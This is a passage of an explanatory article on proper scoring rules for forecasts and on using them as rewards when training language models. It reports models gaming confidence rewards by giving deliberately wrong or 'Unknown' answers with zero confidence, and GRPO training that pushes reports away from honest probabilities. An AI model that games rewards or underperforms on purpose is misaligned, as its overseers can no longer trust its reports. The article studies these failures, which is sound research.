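*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) used it to compare the AI model GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based weather model covering the United States. They scored 973 runs of each model from January 2022 to August 2024, comparing forecasts up to 48 hours ahead with six-hour rainfall measured at weather stations. HRRR's forecast points are 3 km apart, while GraphCast's are roughly 25 km apart.

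Checking forecasts point by point puts a fine-grained model at a disadvantage. If it predicts a storm of the right size but slightly too far east, it is penalised twice, for a false alarm where it predicted the storm and for a miss where the storm hit. A coarser model that predicts no storm is penalised only for the miss. Loveday and Hertneky therefore treated all of a model's forecasts in the area around a station as equally likely outcomes at that station, and used areas of about the same size for both models.

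With matched areas, HRRR had the better ordinary CRPS at every lead time. But light rain is much more common than heavy rain and accounted for most of that score. When Loveday and Hertneky counted only cutoffs above each station's 99th percentile of rainfall, HRRR was better only at short lead times. In the point-by-point comparison, GraphCast scored better on extremes at every lead time, even though it predicted heavy rain far too rarely.

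This doesn't settle which model is better at extremes. In the smaller matched area, GraphCast supplied one value and HRRR supplied 63, so only HRRR's forecast could represent uncertainty. Loveday and Hertneky say their comparison includes the effects of grid spacing. They also corrected each model's usual biases to see how well it could distinguish heavy rain from light. HRRR still did better on extremes six hours ahead. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast did slightly better in the larger area, but the differences were not statistically significant.

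The threshold-weighted CRPS can focus on severe outcomes, but at each cutoff it still uses the squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) removes this symmetry. One of its examples is a policymaker who fears overestimating employment growth more than underestimating it.

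Their asymmetric continuous probability score applies Winkler's asymmetric rule, with its reference probability r, at every cutoff and adds up the results. The score is strictly proper because Winkler's rule is strictly proper at each cutoff. (Iacopini and colleagues treat it as a reward, so their higher scores are better.)

A single setting between 0 and 1 controls the asymmetry, and 0.5 is neutral. In terms of exceedance probabilities, the reference r is 1 minus the setting. A setting of 0.95 gives r = 5%, and decision thresholds below 5% get 361 times the weight of those above it. If the true chance of exceeding some cutoff is 5%, a report of 0% then gets 361 times the penalty of a report of 10%. With a setting of 0.90, which gives r = 10%, the two reports get equal penalties, because the thresholds between each report and the true 5% all lie below r and have equal weight.

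Iacopini and colleagues show how far the setting can change a ranking. They drew 100 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and ranked four forecasts, none of which was right:

| Forecast's mean | Forecast's standard deviation | CRPS | Setting of 0.05 | Setting of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| 0 | 4 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| 0 | 1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
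| −3 | 1 | 4th | 3rd | 4th |

At 0.05, where overestimates are penalised heavily, the forecast centred 1 too high ranks below the one centred 5 too low. At 0.95, the widest forecast, which gives plenty of probability to high values, ranks first. The table comes from a single simulated sample, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

Iacopini and colleagues also define a version with weights on the cutoffs, which accounts for both severity and asymmetry. It uses the same reference probability, r, at every cutoff, so it cannot reflect the flood town's view that misses become relatively worse as the water rises. For ordered levels, an evaluator can remove this limit by choosing a separate r and weight for each boundary.

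### Equitable scores and over-warning

Meteorologists have another family of scores for ordered levels, called equitable scores. A score is equitable if every constant forecast gets the same expected score when outcomes follow their long-run frequencies. A forecaster therefore cannot look skilful by saying "no catastrophe" every day, even though that forecast is nearly always right. The Gerrity score, from 1992, is probably the most popular equitable score.

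Equitability fixes the warning threshold at the event's base rate, whatever the real costs of errors are. Under an elementary score with threshold c, always warning about an event with base rate r costs (1 − r)c on average, and never warning costs r(1 − c). Equitability requires these two costs to be equal, which happens only if c = r. The score therefore favors warning whenever the probability is above the base rate.

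If one incident in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the threshold for warning is 0.1%. A system that gives an incident a 0.2% chance of becoming a catastrophe should therefore warn, although 998 out of 1,000 such warnings will be false. That threshold would be right if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm. But this ratio depends only on how rare catastrophes are, so it would be the same for a trivial event with the same base rate. Taggart and colleagues warn that a public service that optimised such a score could issue so many false alarms that people stopped trusting it.

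They also object that the base rates usually come from the same sample as the forecasts, so nobody knows the exact penalties when the forecasts are made. As the estimated base rate changes, a forecaster might have to lower the probability threshold for issuing a warning from 5% to 2%. They add that with three or more levels, the rule for choosing the best forecast becomes hard to explain to the public.

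The same problem affects the evaluation of AI weather models. Researchers often score rainfall forecasts with SEEPS, an equitable score that divides rainfall into dry, light and heavy categories. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) proves that SEEPS is equivalent to the three-level Gerrity score, and that both are sums of elementary scores with the threshold at each boundary fixed at the base rate.

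Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of dry weather, 50% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. The single forecast with the best expected SEEPS score depends on the local climate:

| Share of days that are dry | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 30% | Dry |
| 50% | Light rain |
| 80% | Heavy rain |

The chances of each kind of weather are the same in all three places. In the driest place, the score rewards a forecast of heavy rain because even a 10% chance is above the base rate there. In the wettest place, it rewards a forecast of dry weather because the chance of dry weather is above its base rate there, so equitable scores can encourage under-warning as well.

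These scores are proper for full probability reports, but they can't be strictly proper, because equitability means that every report gets the same expected score when the true probabilities equal the base rates. Ties can also occur when the true probabilities differ from the base rates. In an example from Taggart and Loveday, temperatures have a long-run mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 10°C, and a forecaster expects 28°C with a standard deviation of 4°C. Reporting a standard deviation of 1°C or 9°C instead would not change the expected score, although the first report is far too confident and the second far too vague.

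Taggart and Loveday point out that an elementary score with its threshold at the base rate can be both proper and equitable because it jumps from one penalty to another. The title of Jolliffe and Stephenson's paper says that proper scores for probabilities can never be equitable, but their proof assumes smooth scores.

Base rates can still help set boundary weights. When the costs of errors are hard to measure, Taggart and colleagues suggest weighting each boundary by 1 divided by the base rate of outcomes passing it, measured over a fixed past period. This keeps common minor events from dominating the average without changing the decision threshold the designers chose.

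## Does the choice of score change what a language model learns?

The same report earns the best score on average under every strictly proper score, so perfect training on any of them would produce the same probabilities. Real training stops well short of perfection, and the score determines which improvements earn the most reward along the way.

Developers often train language models on a score through reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and an update makes the better answers more likely. The update depends on how far apart the scores are. If an event happens, a report of 10% scores 1.61 better than a report of 2% under the logarithmic score, while 60% scores only 0.18 better than 50%. Under the Brier score, the same two gaps are 0.15 and 0.09. Training on the logarithmic score should therefore do more to stop a model from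 giving very low probabilities to events that then happen.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

The usual reward for teaching a model to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't penalize guessing, so it gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) to fix this. The model outputs a confidence along with its answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of that confidence.

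If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. (Adding the correctness reward removes that loophole for the Brier score, but not for the unbounded logarithmic score.)

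Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions came without one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The team then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets of questions. The calibration error in the table sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands:

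| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

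A model that is right 63% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.37. The model trained on correctness alone got that score, so it apparently gave near-100% confidence for almost everything. RLCR largely fixed this on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. Most of the improvement came from removing the false certainty, because always giving 62% confidence would already have scored about 0.24. On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

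The RLCR model is also instructed to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward accounts for most of the gain. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-trained model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without those instructions still achieved 0.09. On unfamiliar questions, the error of 0.21 is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

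RLCR scores a single answer and the model's confidence in it, and counts the answer only as right or wrong. A model asked about the chemical leak would name one level, such as "serious", and state its confidence. If the leak proved catastrophic, "serious" would receive the same score as "none" at the same confidence. Damani and colleagues chose this format because listing a probability for every possible answer is impractical when there are very many. A model could easily list probabilities for the four severity levels.

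### Five proper scores on the same questions

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues published the most direct comparison of proper scores as rewards. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, and tested them on 965 others. The copies differed only in the reward used to train them.

Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used two members of the beta family: the asymmetric Beta(2,8), and Beta(8,8), which concentrates on thresholds near 50%. The fifth reward was the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Each model answered every test question five times. Lower is better in every column except AUROC:

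| Reward | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained model | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Models trained with each reward did better than the untrained model, and the differences between rewards were mostly small. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because only 27% of the training events happened and this score gives little weight to low probabilities. The choice of reward also affected how much the models wrote, with averages ranging from 363 tokens (word fragments) for the spherical score to 2,692 for Beta(8,8).

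Only the Brier and logarithmic models did best on the score used to train them. The model trained on the Beta(2,8) score came third on that score with 0.1003, behind the logarithmic model (0.0993) and the Brier model (0.0996). When Turtel and colleagues counted only one answer per question, it came first with 0.0976. Because the ranking changed with how answers were counted, the experiment gives little reason to think that an asymmetric reward made the model better at the low thresholds the reward emphasised.

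Chance in the training itself is a bigger problem. The table comes from one training run per reward, and a second run with a different random seed can produce a noticeably different model. Turtel and colleagues ran the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three seeds each:

| Reward | Brier score, three runs | Mean Brier score | Logarithmic score, three runs | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
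| Logarithmic | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.510, 0.510, 0.518 | 0.513 |
| Brier | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | 0.526, 0.527, 0.520 | 0.524 |

The logarithmic reward now had the better average Brier score, and the two rewards tied on AUROC. The three Brier runs differed by up to 0.0047, more than the gap between the first and fourth rewards in the first table. On the logarithmic score, all three logarithmic runs beat all three Brier runs, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the two rewards were equally good.

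The models differed more clearly in their kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate useful variation in the forecasts, which follows the outcomes, from noise. Over the three runs, Brier training produced more useful variation, while logarithmic training produced less noise and less bias. Taking the median of several forecasts removes some noise, so it should help a Brier-trained model more. In the original runs, using the median of five answers improved the Brier model's score by 0.0038 and the logarithmic model's by 0.0026.

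### Rewarding closeness on an ordered scale

*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) used computer code to test whether a reward should take the order of outcomes into account, which yes-or-no news questions can't show. GPU kernels are small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips, and automated searches for faster ones have to compile and run thousands of candidates. The researchers trained a language model to predict a candidate's speed from its code, so that a search could run only the promising ones.

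The model compares the candidate with a reference kernel. It gives a probability to each of eight ordered levels, from at least four times slower to more than four times faster. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the news study, with three rewards:

- correctness alone, which is 1 if the most probable level is the measured one and 0 if not;
- correctness plus 1 minus half the Brier score;
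- correctness plus 1 minus the ranked probability score (RPS) divided by seven, the number of boundaries. (The paper calls this the CRPS.)

The tests of the models covered 480 kernels from six tasks and used three measures. "Speed-up recovered" is the best speed-up among the top-ranked candidates divided by the best among all candidates. Candidates are ranked by expected speed-up, and the ratio is averaged over cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 50%. The calibration error uses only the probability of the most likely level. The forecast error is the average gap between the measured speed-up and a typical speed-up for the most likely level.

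The untrained model recovered 82.9% of the available speed-up, with a calibration error of 0.441 and a forecast error of 0.643. Training changed these as follows:

| Reward | Speed-up recovered (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Forecast error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −1.29 points | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correctness + Brier | +2.06 points | −0.106 | +0.130 |
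| Correctness + RPS | −1.05 points | −0.025 | +0.100 |

Only the Brier reward improved the ranking of candidates, and it improved calibration about four times as much as the order-aware reward (RPS) did. Khan and colleagues had expected the order-aware reward to give the better ranking, because it gives partial credit for near misses. It did best only on forecast error, which all three rewards made worse. Averaged over the full range of shares, recovered speed-up changed by +2.10 points with the Brier reward, −0.01 with the RPS and −1.09 with correctness alone.

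Brier training also made confidence a better guide to the size of errors, although the Brier score ignores distance. Khan and colleagues measured how often forecast error rose with confidence when it should have fallen. On this measure, where 0 is ideal, the untrained model scored 0.22, the correctness-trained model 0.52 and the Brier-trained model 0.05.

They then used the Brier-trained model in real searches. The search proposed four times as many candidates as usual but ran only the quarter that the model ranked highest. It found a faster kernel than an ordinary search on three of the six tasks, tied on one, and fell 5% and 7% short on the other two.

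### Why the order-aware reward may have done worse

Khan and colleagues did not test why the RPS did worse than the Brier score, so the explanations here are conjecture.

The arithmetic suggests that the most likely explanation is that the RPS term was too small. Moving probability ε from one level to a neighbouring one, away from the true probabilities, raises the expected penalty by ε² under the halved Brier score but only ε²/7 under the divided RPS. If two neighbouring levels have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, claiming certainty in the likelier one raises the expected penalty by 0.16 under the Brier term and 0.023 under the RPS term, while a correct top choice earns a full point. The two terms are equally strong only when the probability moves from one end of the scale to the other.

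If the RPS term was too weak to matter, the model should have ended up much like the one trained on correctness alone, and it did on all three measures. The change in reasoning length doesn't fit this explanation, because correctness training shortened the model's reasoning by 812 tokens, while adding the RPS lengthened it by 184. Multiplying the RPS term by seven would be a simple way to test whether it was too weak, though some training algorithms rescale rewards in ways that would make the comparison harder to interpret.

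The correctness term may also have worked against the RPS. It gives no credit for a near miss, and when training is short, it can dominate the differences in reward between answers. Training here lasted only 20 rounds of 64 answers for each reward. The combined reward is still strictly proper if the evaluator breaks ties in a fixed order, so the correctness term would have affected what the model learned first rather than what it should eventually report. Training on the RPS alone would show how much the correctness term mattered.

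Two of the three measures suit the Brier score better. The calibration error is based on whether the top level was exactly right, so a near miss counts as a complete failure. The forecast error also uses only the top level. But recovered speed-up uses all eight probabilities, so this does not explain the most surprising result.

The equal steps of the RPS could explain why it had no advantage there. A candidate's expected speed-up depends mainly on the probabilities of the fastest levels. Typical speed-ups for the second and third levels are 0.35 and 0.59, a gap of 0.24, while those for the sixth and seventh are 1.68 and 2.83, a gap of 1.15. The RPS gives both gaps the same weight. An energy score using these speed-ups as values would match the task better. But the Brier score doesn't emphasise the fast levels either, so the weighting of levels can't explain why it did well.

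Finally, the result may be due to chance. Khan and colleagues trained one model per reward and sampled each model's forecasts three times, which measures variation in the answers but not in the training. The untrained model's recovered speed-up had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across the three samples, larger than any of the changes in the table. If the trained models vary as much, chance could easily produce the 3.1-point gap between the Brier and RPS rewards. The Brier reward improved calibration by much more than the sampling variation, but that improvement also comes from a single training run.

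The experiment is therefore weak evidence against order-aware rewards in general. It is better evidence that replacing half the Brier score with an RPS divided by the number of boundaries, without adjusting its weight, can greatly weaken the calibration part of a reward.

### Mixing the two scores

Some developers have added the RPS to another proper score instead of choosing between them. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-Jev*, described an audio model from Alibaba that answers questions about recordings with probabilities rather than text. For ordered ratings, such as speech quality from 1 to 5, its second training stage minimises

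Brier score + 0.25 × RPS / (K − 1),

where K is the number of levels. The first stage uses the logarithmic score, the same quarter-weighted RPS and a small penalty on errors in the average rating.

The model's average rating was typically 0.37 to 0.56 points away from the average human rating, depending on the test. The paper doesn't show how much the RPS contributed to this, because it has no ablation (a version trained without the RPS) and doesn't compare the model before and after the second stage. For ratings, it reports only errors in the average rating and correlations with human ratings, not calibration.

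The effect was probably small in any case. On a five-level scale, shifting probability ε to a neighbouring level incurs a penalty of 2ε² under the Brier score, and the RPS term adds ε²/16, or about 3%. Even for a shift from one end of the scale to the other, the RPS term adds only 12.5%.

*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) uses a similar mixture for a biomedical text model. The reward adds the spherical score to the logarithmic score for every question, and also adds the RPS for questions with ordered levels. The paper compares six training objectives on identical data, but every objective that includes the RPS also includes the spherical score, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of taking order into account.

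### What weather models learned from these scores

Weather researchers have more evidence about training on distance-sensitive scores, because many of their models minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, WeatherCraft, in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*. It works much like a language model, converting each day's global weather into tokens and predicting the next day's tokens. They first trained it on the logarithmic score of the tokens, then fine-tuned it on the CRPS of the weather that the tokens represent.

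For the fine-tuning, the model generated two forecasts at a time, and the score was the unbiased energy-score estimate from those two samples. Li and colleagues tuned the model on forecasts one and two days ahead, but its CRPS improved at every range they tested:

| Days ahead | CRPS before tuning | CRPS after tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0602 | 0.0584 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1065 | 0.1008 | 5.4% |
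| 5 | 0.1526 | 0.1441 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.2252 | 0.2181 | 3.2% |
| 15 | 0.2476 | 0.2421 | 2.2% |

The tuning also slightly improved a measure it did not target, as the error of the average of eight forecasts at 15 days fell from 0.5967 to 0.5906. But the comparison is with the model before any extra training. Comparing the tuned model with one given the same amount of extra training on the logarithmic score would show how much of the gain came from the CRPS.

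In a much simpler setting, Wessel and colleagues compared the two scores on UK wind forecasts. Models fitted with the logarithmic score had a worse CRPS on later data than models fitted with the CRPS, both over the full range of wind speeds and for the strongest winds.

The same team then tried to improve forecasts of strong winds without the distortion that outcome weights had caused. They trained models on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only wind speeds above a cutoff. With the cutoff at each station's 90th percentile, these models scored about 1.3% better on that measure, on average, than models trained on the ordinary CRPS. With the cutoff at the 80th percentile, the improvement was about 0.8%. Probabilities for very strong winds also became better calibrated.

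The gains on strong winds came with worse forecasts of ordinary winds. With the higher cutoff, the ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.64% for one type of model and 2.85% for another. The groups of stations that improved most on strong winds also tended to worsen most overall.

If a model can get two parts of a forecast right at once, it can optimize a proper score without making one part worse to improve the other. These models couldn't get both right, because each had only eight adjustable numbers to describe the winds at a whole group of stations. When no setting fits everywhere, the score determines where the model fits well. A language model is far more flexible, so the trade-off might be smaller, but limited data and training could still force one.

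When Wessel and colleagues added the ordinary CRPS back, training on the CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted CRPS, the first type of model kept nearly all of its improvement on strong winds. Its ordinary CRPS worsened by 1.58% instead of 3.64%, and the second type's worsened by 1.75% instead of 2.85%.

Training on extremes also required a lot of data. The threshold-weighted score gave reliable gains only when the team pooled many stations, and the higher cutoff needed more stations than the lower one. With less than two years of records from a single station, the score brought little benefit. A developer with only a handful of catastrophic incidents to train on would probably face the same difficulty.

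### Training on unequal costs

No published study seems to have trained a language model on a score that both accounts for the order of severity levels and penalises misses more than false alarms. The closest experiments used either Beta(2,8), which is asymmetric but was applied only to yes-or-no questions, or rewards that include the RPS, which penalise errors in both directions equally.

One reason may be that many developers prefer to deal with costs after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues for training a model on a strictly proper score that leaves out the user's preferences, then choosing a decision threshold to match the costs. If safety standards become stricter, the operator can lower the threshold without retraining the model.

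*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) applies this approach to filtering out harmful messages and hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. The scoring model stays fixed, and the operator blocks any input whose score reaches the threshold. The paper treats letting an attack through as the critical failure and blocking a harmless message as a smaller loss, so it tracks the share of allowed inputs that were harmful.

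The argument for separation is strong against outcome weighting, which includes the class-weighted logarithmic score that *Optimal Use of Preferences* uses as its main example of a preference-laden score. The argument is weaker against asymmetric proper scores, because the honest report is still optimal under them and the operator can still change the threshold later.

Separation also works only if the model has learned the distinctions that the threshold requires. If an operator wants to act when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.5%, the model must be able to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from a risk of 1%. Reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, so Brier training barely penalizes the model for failing to learn the difference. The same mistake worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.0067, more than 80 times as much. Both scores treat some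 errors as more important than others, so a developer who leaves costs out of training still has to choose between them.

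## When does a proper score still fail to produce honest reports?

A proper score guarantees only that no report has a better expected score than the true probabilities. This leads to honest reports if the reporter cares only about the expected score, the report cannot affect the outcome, and the reporter receives the score unaltered. Each condition often fails. With language models, the last fails most easily because training software usually changes the score before the model learns from it.

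### Dividing rewards by their spread

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each group of answers to the same question, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction is harmless. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that it only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group.

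Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can train a model away from honest reports. Suppose an event has a true probability of 20%, and the model's two answers are 20% and 10%. If the event happens, the honest report has the better Brier score by 0.17. If it doesn't, the 10% report is better by 0.03. On average, the honest report is better by 0.2 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.01. But with two answers, the division turns any gap into +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one. The honest report now gets +1 a fifth of the time and −1 the rest of the time, an average of −0.6, so training pushes the model towards 10%.

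Larger groups behave the same way once their reports are close together. The score is then nearly a straight line across the group, and the division removes its slope. The remaining reward is the report minus the group's average if the event happens, and the negative of that difference if it doesn't. For a true probability q, the average reward is 2q − 1 times the difference. Training therefore pushes reports down if q is below ½ and up if it is above, just as absolute error does. The argument works for any smooth, strictly proper score.

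Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed exactly this. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a tiny model on the logarithmic score. With the division, it ended up reporting 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell:

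| Training | Calibration error, simulation | AUROC, simulation | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same with and without the division, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

For outcomes with several levels, Ye and colleagues show that the division amounts to accidental outcome weighting. When groups are large, each level's weight is roughly 1 divided by the standard deviation of the scores that the model's reports would get if that level occurred. If those scores have twice the standard deviation after a catastrophe as after anything else, a catastrophe gets half the weight, and the model's best report is 2.6% when the true probability is 5%. The weights change as the model's reports change, so you can't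 simply divide them out at the end. They can also make reports too vague instead of too certain.

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues tested this on a forecasting agent. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Four runs differed only in the reward and the division. These are the results on 230 later events, with lower scores better:

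| Reward | Division? | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Unreadable answers, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

Unreadable answers got the worst possible score, which probably explains about half of the Brier gap between the first two runs but can't explain the equally large gap between the last two. Among answers readable in both runs of a pair, the division still made both scores significantly worse, mostly by making reports too extreme. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

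The division also removes the effect of unequal costs, which is why the earlier attempt at confidence targets failed. If 12 of 16 answers are right and the other 4 are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.73, whether the developer set the penalty for an error at 1 or 99. He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards.

The remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division, as Turtel and colleagues and Damani and colleagues did. Very large penalties can then dominate training, which is one reason to prefer a score with an upper limit. *EmoCaliber* (2025), which describes a model that judges emotions in images, reports that standard GRPO pushed most of the model's confidence levels above 0.9, and that dropping the division and switching to a logarithmic reward largely fixed this. The result doesn't show how much each change helped.

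### Drift penalties, clipping and unreadable answers

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As Turtel and colleagues point out, the model then has to trade forecast quality against staying close to its old habits. Suppose its reports for an event start out averaging 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the true probability is 10%. With a Brier reward and a multiple of 0.005, the best compromise averages 20%. With 0.001 it averages 13%. (This treats the reports as normally distributed and ignores changes in wording.)

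A small penalty does not always ruin calibration. Bereket and Leskovec multiplied theirs by 0.001 and still got good results on the gene task. The simplest remedy is to leave the penalty out.

Clipping keeps the logarithmic score finite but can make it improper. Ye and colleagues prove this for a version that raises the reported probability of the outcome that occurred to at least 0.1%. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 0.05%. Reports of 0.05% and 0% get the same penalty if it happens, but 0% scores slightly better if it doesn't, so the best strategy is to report 0%.

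Turtel and colleagues clip the report itself, so 0% counts as 0.1% whatever the outcome. Reports of 0% and 0.1% then get the same score, which makes the score proper but no longer strictly proper. Neither version of clipping rewards a model for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in a million. An evaluator who needs that distinction has to set the limit well below the smallest probability that matters.

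Unreadable answers also need a penalty, and one that is too low rewards the model for giving them. Under the logarithmic score, an honest report of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.69. If the penalty for an unreadable answer were only 0.5, the model would score better by garbling its answer whenever it was that unsure. Turtel and colleagues therefore set the penalty at 8 under the logarithmic score and 1 under the Brier score, at least as large as the penalty for the worst valid report. Ye and colleagues prove that format penalties leave the best forecasts unchanged as long as some optimal forecaster passes every format check, although the penalties may still affect what the model learns during training.

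A model can also fail to learn the honest report because it never produces it in training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. The RLCR-trained model that He and colleagues tested always stated its confidence in tenths, although its instructions didn't require this. If the true risk is 2% and the model only says 0% or 10%, 0% gets the better expected Brier score. Asking for chances per thousand, or first showing the model examples with finer numbers, might help.

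### When the model also chooses the answer

RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model cannot increase this reward by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero. Damani and colleagues worked out which other scores have this property.

Let a right answer earn λ, and let S₁(p) and S₀(p) be the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, honesty earns on average

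W(p) = λp − pS₁(p) − (1 − p)S₀(p).

For a proper score, the terms containing the slopes of S₁ and S₀ cancel, so the slope of W is λ − (S₁(p) − S₀(p)). Better answers always earn at least as much as worse ones if S₁(p) − S₀(p) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed λ is enough.

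With λ = 1 and the logarithmic score, a model whose best answer has a 20% chance of being right gets −0.30 on average if it gives that answer and reports 20% confidence. It gets about 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. Giving its best answer with honest confidence does better only when that answer has more than a 65% chance of being right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do find this loophole. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions from which they had removed some of the evidence:

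| Reward | Trying pays above | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | 0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × logarithmic | 1.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Under the two rewards with high break-even points, the model gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, but the doubled Brier reward did little harm on another, so the model doesn't always use the loophole.

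The last row suggests that developers who want the logarithmic score can fix this by giving it a small weight and clipping the confidence. With a weight of 0.19, better answers always earn more as long as the model can't state a confidence below about 0.5%.

Even the ordinary RLCR reward gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that a right answer with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one with zero confidence. A model that has a 5% chance of success and reports it honestly earns 0.0025 on average. Cutting the weight on the Brier term to one third, as that paper tries, raises this to 0.034. For graded risks, a simpler fix is to name the severity levels in advance and ask for a probability for each, so that the model has no answer to choose.

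Tan and colleagues also tried rewards that close the loophole but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Honest reports maximised expected reward under all of them, but models trained with lighter penalties for overconfidence tended to become more overconfident than the others. When training is imperfect, an asymmetric proper score may therefore leave reports biased in the direction it penalises less.

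### Prizes and aversion to risk

A contest that rewards only the winner gives forecasters a reason to maximize their chance of winning instead of their expected score. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and the best score on this one question wins a prize. If all ten say 10%, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. A forecaster who says 9% instead beats the other nine if the catastrophe doesn't happen, which they all believe is 90% likely.

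Leaderboards create the same pressure on developers. On a test of 20 incidents, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, there is a 67% chance that no catastrophe occurs. If none does, a system that always reports 0% ranks above one that honestly reports 2%.

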